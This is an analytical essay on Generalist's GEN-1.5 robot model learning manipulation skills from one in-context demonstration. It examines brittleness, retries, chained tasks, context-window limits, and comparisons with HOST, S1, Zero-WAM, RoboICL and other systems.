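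A demonstration would therefore be more useful the more closely the task resembles those in the model's training data. Someone who wants a robot to open jars, stack cups and sweep up crumbs could benefit from the hundreds of thousands of hours other people have spent doing similar things. The owner of a machine that exists in only one factory would have much less relevant data, and might still need to record a training set.

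## Where skills learned from one demonstration fail

Generalist concedes that the ten tasks are "simple and short-horizon" and the success rates "modest." It also says skills learned in context are "currently more brittle than finetuned models." Li adds that nobody yet knows whether physical prompts work with complicated soft objects, on long jobs or in completely unfamiliar scenes.

A skill is brittle if its success rate falls sharply when conditions change, which is different from having a low success rate under normal conditions. A robot that opens 59% of jars under the kitchen light and 59% next to a sunny window is unreliable but not brittle. One that opens 95% under the kitchen light and 40% next to the window is brittle, although it does very well in its usual place. The simplest measure is the loss of success:

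B = S(normal) − S(changed)

The text of Generalist's post gives no success rate under changed conditions for either the prompted or the trained robot, so it is unknown how much more brittle the prompted one is. The difference also depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of successes. If moving the jar lowered success from 59% to 39% with a prompt and from 83% to 63% after ten gradient steps, both robots would lose 20 points, but the prompted one would lose about a third of its successes and the trained one about a quarter. Generalist may also have used "brittle" loosely to mean that prompted skills fail more often, which the two averages already show.

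Generalist reports that prompted skills can generalize to some perturbations, and that the robot can improvise and recover from mistakes while using them. The 59% success rate presumably already includes these recoveries.

### How to measure brittleness

To measure how brittle the skills are, a team would repeat the ten tasks while changing one thing at a time. It could move the jar 5, 15 and then 30 cm from its position in the demonstration, replace it with a taller jar and then a plastic one, and dim the lights and then add a lamp at the side. The team would test the prompted and trained robots on the same arrangements in random order.

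Detecting a drop in success from 59% to 39% would take about 95 attempts under each condition, or nine or ten per task. Showing that prompted skills are more brittle than trained ones would take many more, because the team has to compare two drops. If the prompted robot lost 20 points and the trained one lost 10, confirming the difference would take about 640 attempts in each of the four conditions.

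Skild AI ran a graded test of this kind on its model S1. It reused the five stages from its test of distance from the training data, but kept the training conditions fixed and moved the scene away from the demonstration. S1 could still handle shifted and replacement objects. Its success fell significantly only when the new layout required the other arm for half the actions, so that the demonstrated plan no longer fit. Skild AI trained S1 to follow demonstrations from different scenes. Generalist says it did not train GEN-1.5 this way, so GEN-1.5 might fail after smaller changes. Skild AI offers only video examples for changes in lighting.

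Conditions can also change during an attempt. In *RoboTTT*, Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026) tested this with an Nvidia robot model that has several minutes of memory. While the robot assembled a toy car, a person removed the roof or a tire that it had just installed. The robot put the roof back in 15 of 20 trials and the tire in 18 of 20. A version of the underlying model with no memory put the roof back in 10 trials and the tire in 11. Giving that version one earlier image as memory lowered those counts to 3 and 5.

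Memory can also cause problems when someone undoes part of the work. In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (Patel, Pekarek and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot copied a drawing from one demonstration, and the researchers erased part of its work midway. This raised the drawing error about twice as much for ICRT, an earlier model that keeps the whole attempt in its context, as for the team's own model, which keeps only a short history. The short-history model went back to the part of the demonstration that matched the erased canvas and continued from there. GEN-1.5 keeps 18 to 27 seconds of live history, so if someone screws the lid back on a jar, images of the open jar stay in its context for a while. How this affects the robot is unknown.

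A poor demonstration can make the learned skill less accurate. Patel and colleagues found that slowing their demonstrations by a quarter raised the drawing error by 6%, adding a slight tremor raised it by 8%, and adding three pauses raised it by 24%. These effects are moderate, but a first-time user is likely to hesitate while recording, and with GEN-1.5 each second of hesitation also uses up a second of the context window.

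### Doing the wrong task well

A prompted robot can also move skillfully but do the wrong thing. Patel and colleagues trained a model on three ways of folding a sweater and used a new demonstration to show it which fold to make. In 25 attempts at folding the bottom up, it succeeded 15 times. In the other ten, it made a different fold, or began correctly with one arm while the other folded a sleeve. A comparison model that received the instruction in words succeeded all 25 times.

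The researchers suggest that the model had trained on too few tasks to learn which details of a demonstration identify the task. GEN-1.5's pretraining was far more varied, which should help. But Generalist does not break down its failures, so the 41% of attempts that failed could include both attempts where the lid slipped and attempts where the robot did something else with the jar.

Such errors are more likely in cluttered scenes, where the same movement can serve several purposes. A hand reaching toward a shelf could be going for any of five jars. Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ICLR*, trained robot models in simulated scenes that allowed several tasks, then prompted them with demonstrations of tasks they had not seen. One model, ICRT, succeeded 44% of the time in one set of scenes but less than 1% in kitchen and study scenes. The team then trained a similar model to predict the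 gripper's path across the camera image as well as its motions, and added these paths to the demonstrations. The best version raised average success across all the scenes from 16% to 54%. Many of the original failures therefore came from how the models interpreted the demonstrations, and better motor skills alone might not have prevented them.

### When improvisation helps and when it hurts

Generalist's best examples of flexibility come from lightly fine-tuned models, not prompted ones. These examples include sweeping with a banana, removing the paper from the bowl, switching hands, and using one gripper to pull off a Lego brick that had stuck to the other's fingertips.

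Generalist has observed more improvisation with fewer gradient steps. If that trend continues down to zero steps, the prompted robot should improvise most. The post doesn't report how often the robot improvised at any number of steps, and the videos can't show this. Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a demonstration video may show the one success in 100 attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do.

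The same freedom could make the robot less reliable. If a model trained to place one block sorts several by color, that is welcome when someone wants a tidy table but a failure when the next machine expects the blocks in their original order. Putting the paper back over the bowl could be helpful or a nuisance. In its April post on GEN-1, Generalist called such unplanned behavior "at times a liability" and wrote that success depends on the user and includes what the robot should not do. One of its examples was a robot reaching for a falling object, which could save a cup or hit someone's hand.

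Whether improvisation raises or lowers the success rate depends on how often the robot needs it. Let u be the share of attempts in which something blocks the demonstrated method, v the share of those that improvisation rescues, and w the share of ordinary attempts that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

uv − (1 − u)w

In a messy kitchen, something might be in the way in 20% of attempts. If improvising rescues half of those, it adds 10 percentage points to the success rate, which is a net gain as long as it spoils fewer than one in eight of the other attempts. On a production line where only 1% of attempts meet an obstacle, the same rescue rate would add half a point, and spoiling about one in 200 ordinary attempts would cancel that gain. Generalist has not published how often obstacles occur, how often improvising rescues an attempt, or how often it spoils one.

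### What the success rates mean in use

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before, the first failure comes on average at attempt 1/(1 − p). A chain of k tasks succeeds with probability p^k, and a single task with up to three tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. The table applies these formulas to GEN-1.5's two averages and to the 99% that GEN-1 reached on other tasks:

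| | 59% (one demonstration) | 83% (ten gradient steps) | 99% (GEN-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempt of first failure | 2.4 | 5.9 | 100 |
| Two tasks in a row | 35% | 69% | 98% |
| Five tasks in a row | 7% | 39% | 95% |
| One task, up to three tries | 93% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| Five tasks, up to three tries each | 70% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The difference between 59% and 83% matters more when a robot must complete several tasks in a row than when it does only one. After ten gradient steps, a five-task job succeeds more than five times as often as with prompts alone. Retries help even more, raising the prompted robot's success on the same job from 7% to 70%. A simple way to detect failures and start again could therefore improve success more than a moderately better model would.

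The figures for retries hold only if the robot or a person notices every failure and can restore the scene. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, when the drill missed a screw on the toy car, the models with little or no memory carried on as though they had tightened it. A wrong fold is also hard to notice if it is neat, because nothing looks broken. Some failures can't be undone, such as when the robot tips the jar over and sauce runs across the table.

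Let c be the share of failures that nobody notices or that nobody can undo. With up to three tries, the success rate becomes

p(1 + r + r²), where r = (1 − p)(1 − c)

If a quarter of failures end the job, the prompted robot succeeds within three tries 83% of the time, compared with 93% if it can always retry. Unlimited tries would raise the 83% only to 85%. The trained robot reaches about 95% with three tries, and further tries add almost nothing.

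Attempts may also fail for a shared reason. If every failure came from a lid too tight for the gripper to turn, the second and third tries would fail too, and success would stay at 59%. Moving the jar or loading a different demonstration before retrying might help in such cases.

Chains have a similar problem, since each task starts wherever the last one stopped. A zipper that is two thirds open may count as a success when the robot is only opening pouches, yet leave too little room for the gripper to reach the money. Such errors can build up along the chain and push its success rate below p^k. Skild AI scored long tasks step by step and avoided this problem by having people repair the scene after a failure, so that the robot could attempt every step. That method measures each step fairly but doesn't show how often the robot would finish the whole job alone.

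The length of a run without failures depends on what counts as a failure. Generalist reports that GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row "without intervention." At a 99% success rate, the chance of 1,800 straight successes would be about one in 70 million. GEN-1 must therefore have been far more reliable than 99% at this task, or it dropped some blocks and picked them up again without help. For a factory, recovering without help would be nearly as good, because the main problem with a failure is often that a person has to come and fix it.

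### Chained prompts and the 30-second window

Generalist has prompted the robot with demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and taking out the money, both separately and together in the context window. Given both together, the robot did the two tasks as one continuous movement, though nobody had recorded the transition between them. It repositioned itself, changed its grip and corrected errors in ways that neither demonstration contained.

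The post gives no success rate for the combination. If each task succeeded 59% of the time and the transition never failed, the robot would complete both in 35% of attempts, or 31% if the transition worked nine times in ten. At 35%, the company would need about three attempts on average to film one success. The video therefore shows that the robot can chain the tasks, but it could still fail more often than it succeeds.

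The two demonstrations also have to share the window with the live images. With k demonstrations of ℓ seconds each, the time left for live history is

30 − kℓ seconds

Two 12-second demonstrations leave six seconds of the 30-second window, half the length of either task, so the start of an attempt would drop out of the window before the attempt ended. Five six-second demonstrations fill the window. Even the demonstrations for the five-task job in the table therefore won't all fit at once unless they are unusually short.

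The robot can still work for longer than 30 seconds, because old images leave the window as new ones arrive. An operator or a program could also load each demonstration when the robot reaches that part of the job, but would then have to decide when the zipper is open enough to load the next one. A wrong decision has the same effect as an unnoticed failure.

The window also limits what the robot can remember. This matters a great deal when the scene looks the same before and after a step. A robot that put sugar in a cup of coffee 40 seconds ago can't tell from the cup that it did, and GEN-1.5 would no longer have the images. The limit hardly matters in tasks such as packing one block after another, where the scene shows what to do next.

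Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of longer memory on three assembly tasks lasting one to five minutes. They pretrained copies of their model on stretches of different lengths and scored how much of each task the robot completed. The copy trained on about half a minute, the length of GEN-1.5's window, scored 43.9%, and the one trained on more than four minutes scored 71.5%. The half-minute copy did no better than the original model given one earlier image, which scored 45.6%. Their model compresses its past instead of discarding it, so the scores don't apply to GEN-1.5, but they suggest that half a minute is too short for such tasks.

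Long tasks remained unreliable even with a longer memory. The Nvidia robot completed the longest task, a five-minute assembly with ten stages, in 2 of 10 trials, and the comparison models never completed it. If the stages were independent and equally difficult, a 20% success rate would imply about 85% per stage, slightly above GEN-1.5's 83% average after ten gradient steps. Under the same assumptions, a ten-stage task would succeed 16% of the time at 83% per stage, and about once in 200 attempts at 59%, GEN-1.5's average from one demonstration.

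### From a prompt to a reliable skill

Generalist proposes to address the low success rate by starting with a prompt and training later. The prompt quickly gives the robot a base level of performance that Generalist says "can be subsequently refined towards mastery." For mastery, the company refers to GEN-1, which used about an hour of robot data per task. Even with that data, Generalist says, some of the tasks it tried did not reach 99% success.

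The post does not describe the steps between the prompt and mastery, or follow any task from 59% to 99%. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so later training starts from the same pretrained model as it would have without the prompt. The prompted robot could contribute training data by trying to open the jar repeatedly while a person or a program keeps the recordings of successful attempts. At 59%, it would need about 85 attempts to produce 50 successes. If each success lasted six seconds, an hour of them would take about 1,000 attempts, and the jar would have to be closed again after each one. These recordings would have an advantage over recordings of people because they would show the robot's own arms.

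Training only on successes can leave weaknesses in place. If the robot always fails when the jar stands near the edge of the table, the training set will contain no recordings of a jar there. People can fill the gap by taking over when the robot goes wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested two ways of using such corrections on the toy car. Training only on the human corrections improved the two models with long memories by 13% on average. The second method used the same recordings but also put the robot's mistakes into its memory, without training it to imitate them, so that it could learn which correction belongs to which mistake. This improved the researchers' main model by 36%, mostly because the robot recovered better after wrong actions.

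Refinement may also make a robot less flexible. Generalist reports that improvisation weakens as gradient steps accumulate. If so, a robot trained for thousands of steps might open the usual jar almost every time but be less inventive when something blocks its way. GEN-1 could still improvise after its training, so the loss is not total, but Generalist hasn't measured its size.

The choice between prompting and training depends on how often the task comes up. Suppose that recording the other 49 or so demonstrations takes half an hour and that each failure wastes a minute of someone's time. Training prevents 24 failures in every 100 attempts, so it saves back the half hour after about 125 attempts. A household that opens a jar every other day would need eight months to reach that number. A packing station that repeats a task every ten seconds would reach it in about 20 minutes, but at an 83%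 success rate it would still fail about once a minute.

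## Other robots that learn from one demonstration

Generalist makes two slightly different claims to be first. At the start of its post, it calls GEN-1.5 the first model it knows of in which one-shot and few-shot learning of physical skills "have emerged at scale." Later, it calls GEN-1.5 the first it knows of with a general ability to learn "a wide range of dexterous closed-loop physical tasks" from one or a few demonstrations. An earlier robot trained specifically to follow demonstrations of many tasks would disprove the second claim but not the first, because its ability would have come from that training rather than emerged.

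For the one-shot result, the claim has five parts:

- The robot receives a single demonstration.
- The model's weights do not change.
- The method works for a wide range of tasks.
- The robot corrects its motions during the attempt.
- Nobody trained the model to learn from demonstrations.

### From stacking blocks to prompts made of motion

Generalist acknowledges that many earlier systems, including some by its own team, learned in context. It says they handled only a few variations of a task, or worked only with particular objects, sensors or types of task. One of its oldest examples is MIT's Copy Demo of 1970, in which a robot looked at a structure of toy blocks and built a copy.

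*See Once, Then Act* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits Duan and colleagues with first formulating one-shot imitation learning in 2017. The 2017 model received one successful demonstration and the robot's current observation, and used attention to predict the next action. It therefore already combined a single demonstration, fixed weights and correction during the attempt. But it only stacked blocks, and the researchers had trained it specifically for this use.

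Finn and colleagues also extended their meta-learning method to robots that learn from a single demonstration. Generalist's post separately claims that, as far as the company knows, nobody had seen skills learned in so few gradient steps. That claim is easier to defend if it is limited to models that, unlike Finn's, were not trained to adapt quickly.

In 2024, Fu, Huang and colleagues came closer to GEN-1.5's approach with ICRT, which treats a robot recording as a sequence of sensor readings and motions and predicts what comes next, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested ICRT on simulated tasks absent from its training data. It succeeded 64% of the time when the new tasks involved different objects, 5% when they differed in spatial layout, and 1% when they had different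 goals. With goals from their training data, ICRT and two similar models reached 86% to 90%, so they probably had adequate motor skills but struggled to infer a new goal from a demonstration. However, each model had trained on only a few tasks, so the test doesn't show what the same design could do with far more data.

Later systems trained on much more data. *See Once, Then Act* describes ViVLA, a model that watches one video and then attempts the task, which was trained on 892,911 pairs of recordings. The paper reported gains of more than 38% on unfamiliar real-world tasks with human videos, eight months before GEN-1.5.

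### HOST tested 50 tasks a month earlier

Many of the same researchers published a broader test in July 2026. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HOST*, gave a two-armed robot with simple grippers one human video of each of 50 new tasks. The robot attempted each task 20 times, with the objects in random positions, and human judges assessed the attempts against a written criterion for each task. The team reports that the robot acquired a usable skill for every task with no change to the weights. It also reports an average success rate of 62%, which apparently covers only the tasks on which it compared HOST with other models.

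HOST first estimates how far the robot has progressed through the demonstrated task, then predicts what the robot's own cameras should see next, and finally works out the motions that would produce those images. The team first trained it on 193,462 robot recordings of 229 tasks, using one recording as the demonstration for another of the same task, and then added 5,847 human videos.

HOST also corrects itself during an attempt. Average success fell by 9 percentage points when a person moved an object while the robot was working, by 6 in a different scene, by 4 with unfamiliar objects and by 1 under new lighting.

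HOST weakens Generalist's claim about a wide range of tasks. It used one demonstration, kept its weights fixed, corrected its motions and covered five times as many tasks as Generalist's test. Generalist could object that HOST's tasks were less dexterous, but it doesn't define "dexterous," and both systems use simple grippers. The results came out weeks apart, so Generalist may well not have known about HOST. HOST doesn't weaken Generalist's claim about emergence, because the team trained HOST to follow demonstrations.

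The team's experiments also make GEN-1.5's result more surprising. HOST succeeded 21% of the time when it received the whole video. Showing it only the part that matched the robot's progress raised this to 45%, and training it to predict the next stage of the video raised it to 62%. GEN-1.5 gets the whole demonstration at once and, according to Generalist, had no training in how to use it, yet it averaged 59%. This could be because its pretraining was much broader, because its prompts include recorded motions, which a human video lacks, or because its tasks were more familiar.

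With one video, HOST outperformed three other models that had been fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task. The best of them reached 56%, 6 points below HOST. Generalist found the opposite, as GEN-1.5 improved by 24 points when it was trained on about as many demonstrations instead of being prompted. An important difference is that HOST was compared with other models, some with different pretraining, while Generalist used the same pretrained weights in both conditions.

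Fine-tuning also made those models worse at tasks they had already mastered. On seven such tasks, even the best model kept only 43% of its original performance after training on a new task. GEN-1.5's ten gradient steps may reduce earlier performance less because they change the weights so little.

### Zero-WAM and S1 also trained on demonstrations

Few training datasets pair a human video with a robot doing the same task, so for *Zero-WAM*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used video-generating models to turn robot recordings into about 74,000 artificial human videos covering 8,600 tasks. During training, a model can often predict the robot's next motion from its recent motions alone, so it may learn to ignore the human video. To prevent this, the team also trained Zero-WAM to predict what the robot's cameras would see several steps later.

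In simulation, Zero-WAM averaged 47% success on seven tasks absent from its training data, with 300 attempts at each. Success rates ranged from 9% for stacking three blocks to 85% for placing an empty cup. In a more controlled test of what the human video contributed, the team trained two versions of the same video-generating model on only the simulator's other 43 tasks. The version given written instructions succeeded 11% of the time, and the version given human videos succeeded 36% of the time.

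Zero-WAM tested a real two-armed robot with 30 attempts per type of task. The robot succeeded in 53% of attempts at putting objects into containers, 33% at handling three objects in a demonstrated order and 17% at inserting two table legs. The team had already trained it on these types of task, and only the particular objects, sequences or target holes were new. This real-world test is much narrower than Generalist's, but Zero-WAM reports the number of attempts and includes comparison models.

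Skild AI's S1 learned unusually long tasks, lasting up to ten minutes, from one human video each. It potted a plant, cooked pancakes, made pour-over coffee and assembled a kit. In the plant task, the robot began moving autonomously 11 minutes after recording started. Skild AI claims S1 is the first robot model to learn tasks this long in context without having seen them in training.

If every step succeeded independently at S1's average of 66%, the robot would finish a twelve-step job without help less than 1% of the time. The videos show it can sometimes complete long jobs, but Skild AI doesn't report how often, or how many tasks and attempts the 66% covers.

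Skild AI's post about S1 cites Generalist's, so S1 can't disprove that GEN-1.5 was first. It does show that another company soon had a robot doing much longer tasks from one video. Skild AI trained S1 specifically for this. With 1,000 hours of data, S1's method scored 43% on familiar tasks, compared with 53% for written instructions, and it did better than written instructions only with more data.

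### GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller

The systems closest to GEN-1.5 on the question of emergence use general models not built to control robots. *RoboICL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-6 Astra to control a robot arm with the few-shot method described earlier. The model plans a short series of movements, observes the result and plans the next series.

The team tested three real tasks: putting a peg in a hole, folding a towel and building a bridge. Over five attempts at each, the average score rose from 14 out of 100 without a demonstration to 63 with one and 79 with three. The scores include partial credit for completed stages. Even with three demonstrations, the robot fully inserted the peg in only two of five attempts.

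In simulation, one demonstration raised the score for building a tower from 16 to 100 and for folding clothes from 4 to 84, but lowered the score for sorting objects from 100 to 71. With five attempts per task, some of this variation is chance. If demonstrations affect GEN-1.5 as unevenly, its 59% average could include tasks the robot would have done better without a demonstration.

*In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model in a system called GPT-Policy. Adding a human demonstration video raised success from zero in three attempts to two in three, both for picking up a towel and for picking up a notebook. If the video made no difference, all four successes would fall in the attempts with a video about one time in 25, so this is decent evidence for such a tiny test. The results for reinserting a plug are less useful because the paper's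 table gives two successes in three with recorded motions, while its text gives zero.

These systems match several parts of Generalist's claim, and their developers did no robot training. But GPT-6 Astra is poorly suited to continuous correction. GEN-1.5 outputs 100 commands per second, while GPT-Policy's attempts with a human video took 16 to 19 minutes on average, largely because the robot has to wait for the model between movements. Cheng and colleagues also saw the two arms collide repeatedly. They acknowledge that GPT-6 Astra's pretraining is unknown, so it is as hard to tell whether the skills were new as it is with GEN-1.5.

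### Rehearsal and tables of numbers

A demonstration in the prompt doesn't always help such models. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1-Sol, a later OpenAI model, on ten simulated tasks. The model succeeded 68.0% of the time with only a written instruction and 67.5% when a demonstration was added. Its success rate rose to 78.5% when it could also rehearse in a simulator before the test.

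The RoboScript system keeps the model's weights fixed. After each practice attempt, it revises a written guide to the task, noting, for example, where to hold an object. It succeeded 83.4% of the time across all 50 tasks in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator. A real robot of a different design, using the guides written in simulation, succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts across four tasks.

RoboScript needs only one demonstration, but it also practices each task on about a dozen scenes, which GEN-1.5 doesn't do. In the real-world test, the team planned all the movements in advance and the robot didn't replan, so that test doesn't match Generalist's claim about correction during the attempt.

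Xu and colleagues used an existing model from further outside robotics, trained to predict missing numbers in a table from a few complete rows. They turned each moment of a demonstration into a row that paired a compressed description of the camera images and the robot's position with the next eight actions. The robot's current view then became a new row, and the model filled in the actions.

The TabAct system was tested only in simulation. With one demonstration, it succeeded 62.7% of the time on nine tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and 49.3% of the time on five from the Meta-World benchmark. Five demonstrations raised the LIBERO result to 81.3% with no training. When the team kept the starting scene the same and changed only the demonstration, the robot carried out the demonstrated goal in 75.6% of attempts, which is good evidence that it was using the demonstration.

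TabAct and GEN-1.5 each seem to have acquired a different ability without direct training. TabAct's developers trained the table model specifically to learn from examples, but not to control robots. Generalist trained GEN-1.5 on physical activity and says it didn't train it to learn from examples, a combination that is still unusual among these systems.

The same study included a replay baseline, which copied the action recorded at the most similar moment in the demonstration. It succeeded 41.8% of the time on LIBERO and 38.1% on Meta-World. These results show that a robot can complete a fair number of short tasks from one demonstration with very little understanding of them, though copying may work less well on a physical robot.

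### Robots that need no demonstration

Other developers are trying to make demonstrations unnecessary. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, takes written instructions, optional notes on how fast and how well to do the task, and images of the next intermediate goal. A second model can generate these images. If the task is to open a jar, an image might show the lid lying beside it. The image gives less information about how to move than a demonstration would, but nobody has to perform the task first.

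In *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), Dream Labs reports that its model Dream-1 can perform tasks on two-armed robots when neither the task nor the robot was in its training data. Selected videos show it folding a shirt and pulling the cap off a highlighter without being given a demonstration.

Neither model contradicts Generalist's claim, because neither learns from a demonstration. But they make a no-prompt control more important, since a robot that can uncap a pen from a written instruction may not need a demonstration.

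### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

The table gives the main one-demonstration result for each system. All of them kept their weights fixed while learning the task.

| System (2026) | Demonstration | Trained to learn from demonstrations? | Tasks and attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOST (July) | Human video | Yes | 50 real tasks, 20 attempts each | 62% success, apparently on a subset |
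| GEN-1.5 (August) | Recording with motions | No, according to Generalist | 10 real tasks, attempts not given | 59% success |
| S1 (August) | Human video | Yes | Not given | 66% of steps, with human repairs |
| Zero-WAM (August) | Human video | Yes | 7 simulated tasks, 300 attempts each | 47% success |
| RoboICL (autumn) | Robot recording with motions | No robot training | 3 real tasks, 5 attempts each | 63 out of 100 for progress |
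| GPT-Policy (autumn) | Human video | No robot training | 2 real tasks, 3 attempts each | 4 successes in 6 |
| RoboScript (November) | Simulated recording, plus rehearsal | No robot training | 50 simulated tasks, 20 attempts each | 83% success |
| TabAct (November) | Simulated recording with motions | On tables of numbers, not robots | 14 simulated tasks, 2,100 attempts in all | 63% and 49% success |

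The scores alone don't show that RoboScript is the best of these and Zero-WAM the worst. Both teams used the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator, but the Zero-WAM team tested its model on seven tasks kept out of training, while RoboScript had practiced all of its tasks in that simulator. The Zero-WAM team also adjusted the success criteria for two tasks.

LingBot-VA, a robot model that both teams used for comparison, shows how much such choices matter. It succeeded 17% of the time on the seven tasks when it hadn't trained on them. After training on all 50 tasks, it reached 81% in ordinary scenes and 35% when the simulator varied the lighting, textures and table height. The gap between its highest and lowest success rates in the same simulator is larger than the gap between RoboScript and Zero-WAM.

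Comparisons across real robots are even harder, because a robot with a stronger gripper may open a jar that one with a better model can't. S1's 66% and RoboICL's 63 would probably both fall if their developers counted only tasks completed without help. GEN-1.5's 59% might rise or fall under HOST's criteria.

### What a shared test would need

For a fair comparison, an outside group would have to choose the tasks after the developers had finished training their models. Otherwise a company could add the test tasks to its training data, deliberately or not. The group would also need to control the demonstration each robot receives. GEN-1.5 normally takes a recording that includes motions, while HOST and S1 take a video. One person could perform each task once with handheld grippers while a separate camera filmed it, which would give every system the same performance in the form it accepts.

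The systems would still receive different information. In GPT-Policy's test with a bottle cap, the robot succeeded in two of three attempts when given a video and in all three when also given the recorded motions. A test with more attempts should therefore run each model with and without the motions, if the model accepts both kinds of input.

Testing every model on one type of robot would remove hardware differences but might favor any model already trained on it. Chen and colleagues, for instance, have tested HOST on only one robot. A fair compromise would let each team adapt its model to the shared robot with the same amount of data from unrelated tasks.

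A 30-second time limit would rule out GPT-6 Astra almost entirely, and a 30-minute limit would hide its biggest weakness. The group could let every attempt run for 30 minutes and report how many had succeeded after 30 seconds, five minutes and the full time.

The group should also include a program that only copies the recorded actions, and the two controls that Huang and colleagues recommend, one with no demonstration and one with a demonstration of a different task.

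Distinguishing a true success rate of 59% from one of 62% would take about 4,200 attempts with each robot, which is hardly practical. Eighteen attempts at each of 20 tasks would be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points.

GPT-6 Astra and several specialized robot models have already been tested on the same 30 simulated tasks in RoboDojo, the benchmark RoboICL used for its simulated results. RoboDojo would be a poor fit for GEN-1.5, which had no simulated images in its pretraining. A test on real robots would suit it better, but the published comparisons for the other systems in the table don't include GEN-1.5. Outsiders can't run the model without a partnership with Generalist, so the company would have to supply it to an independent group or let that group supervise the test.
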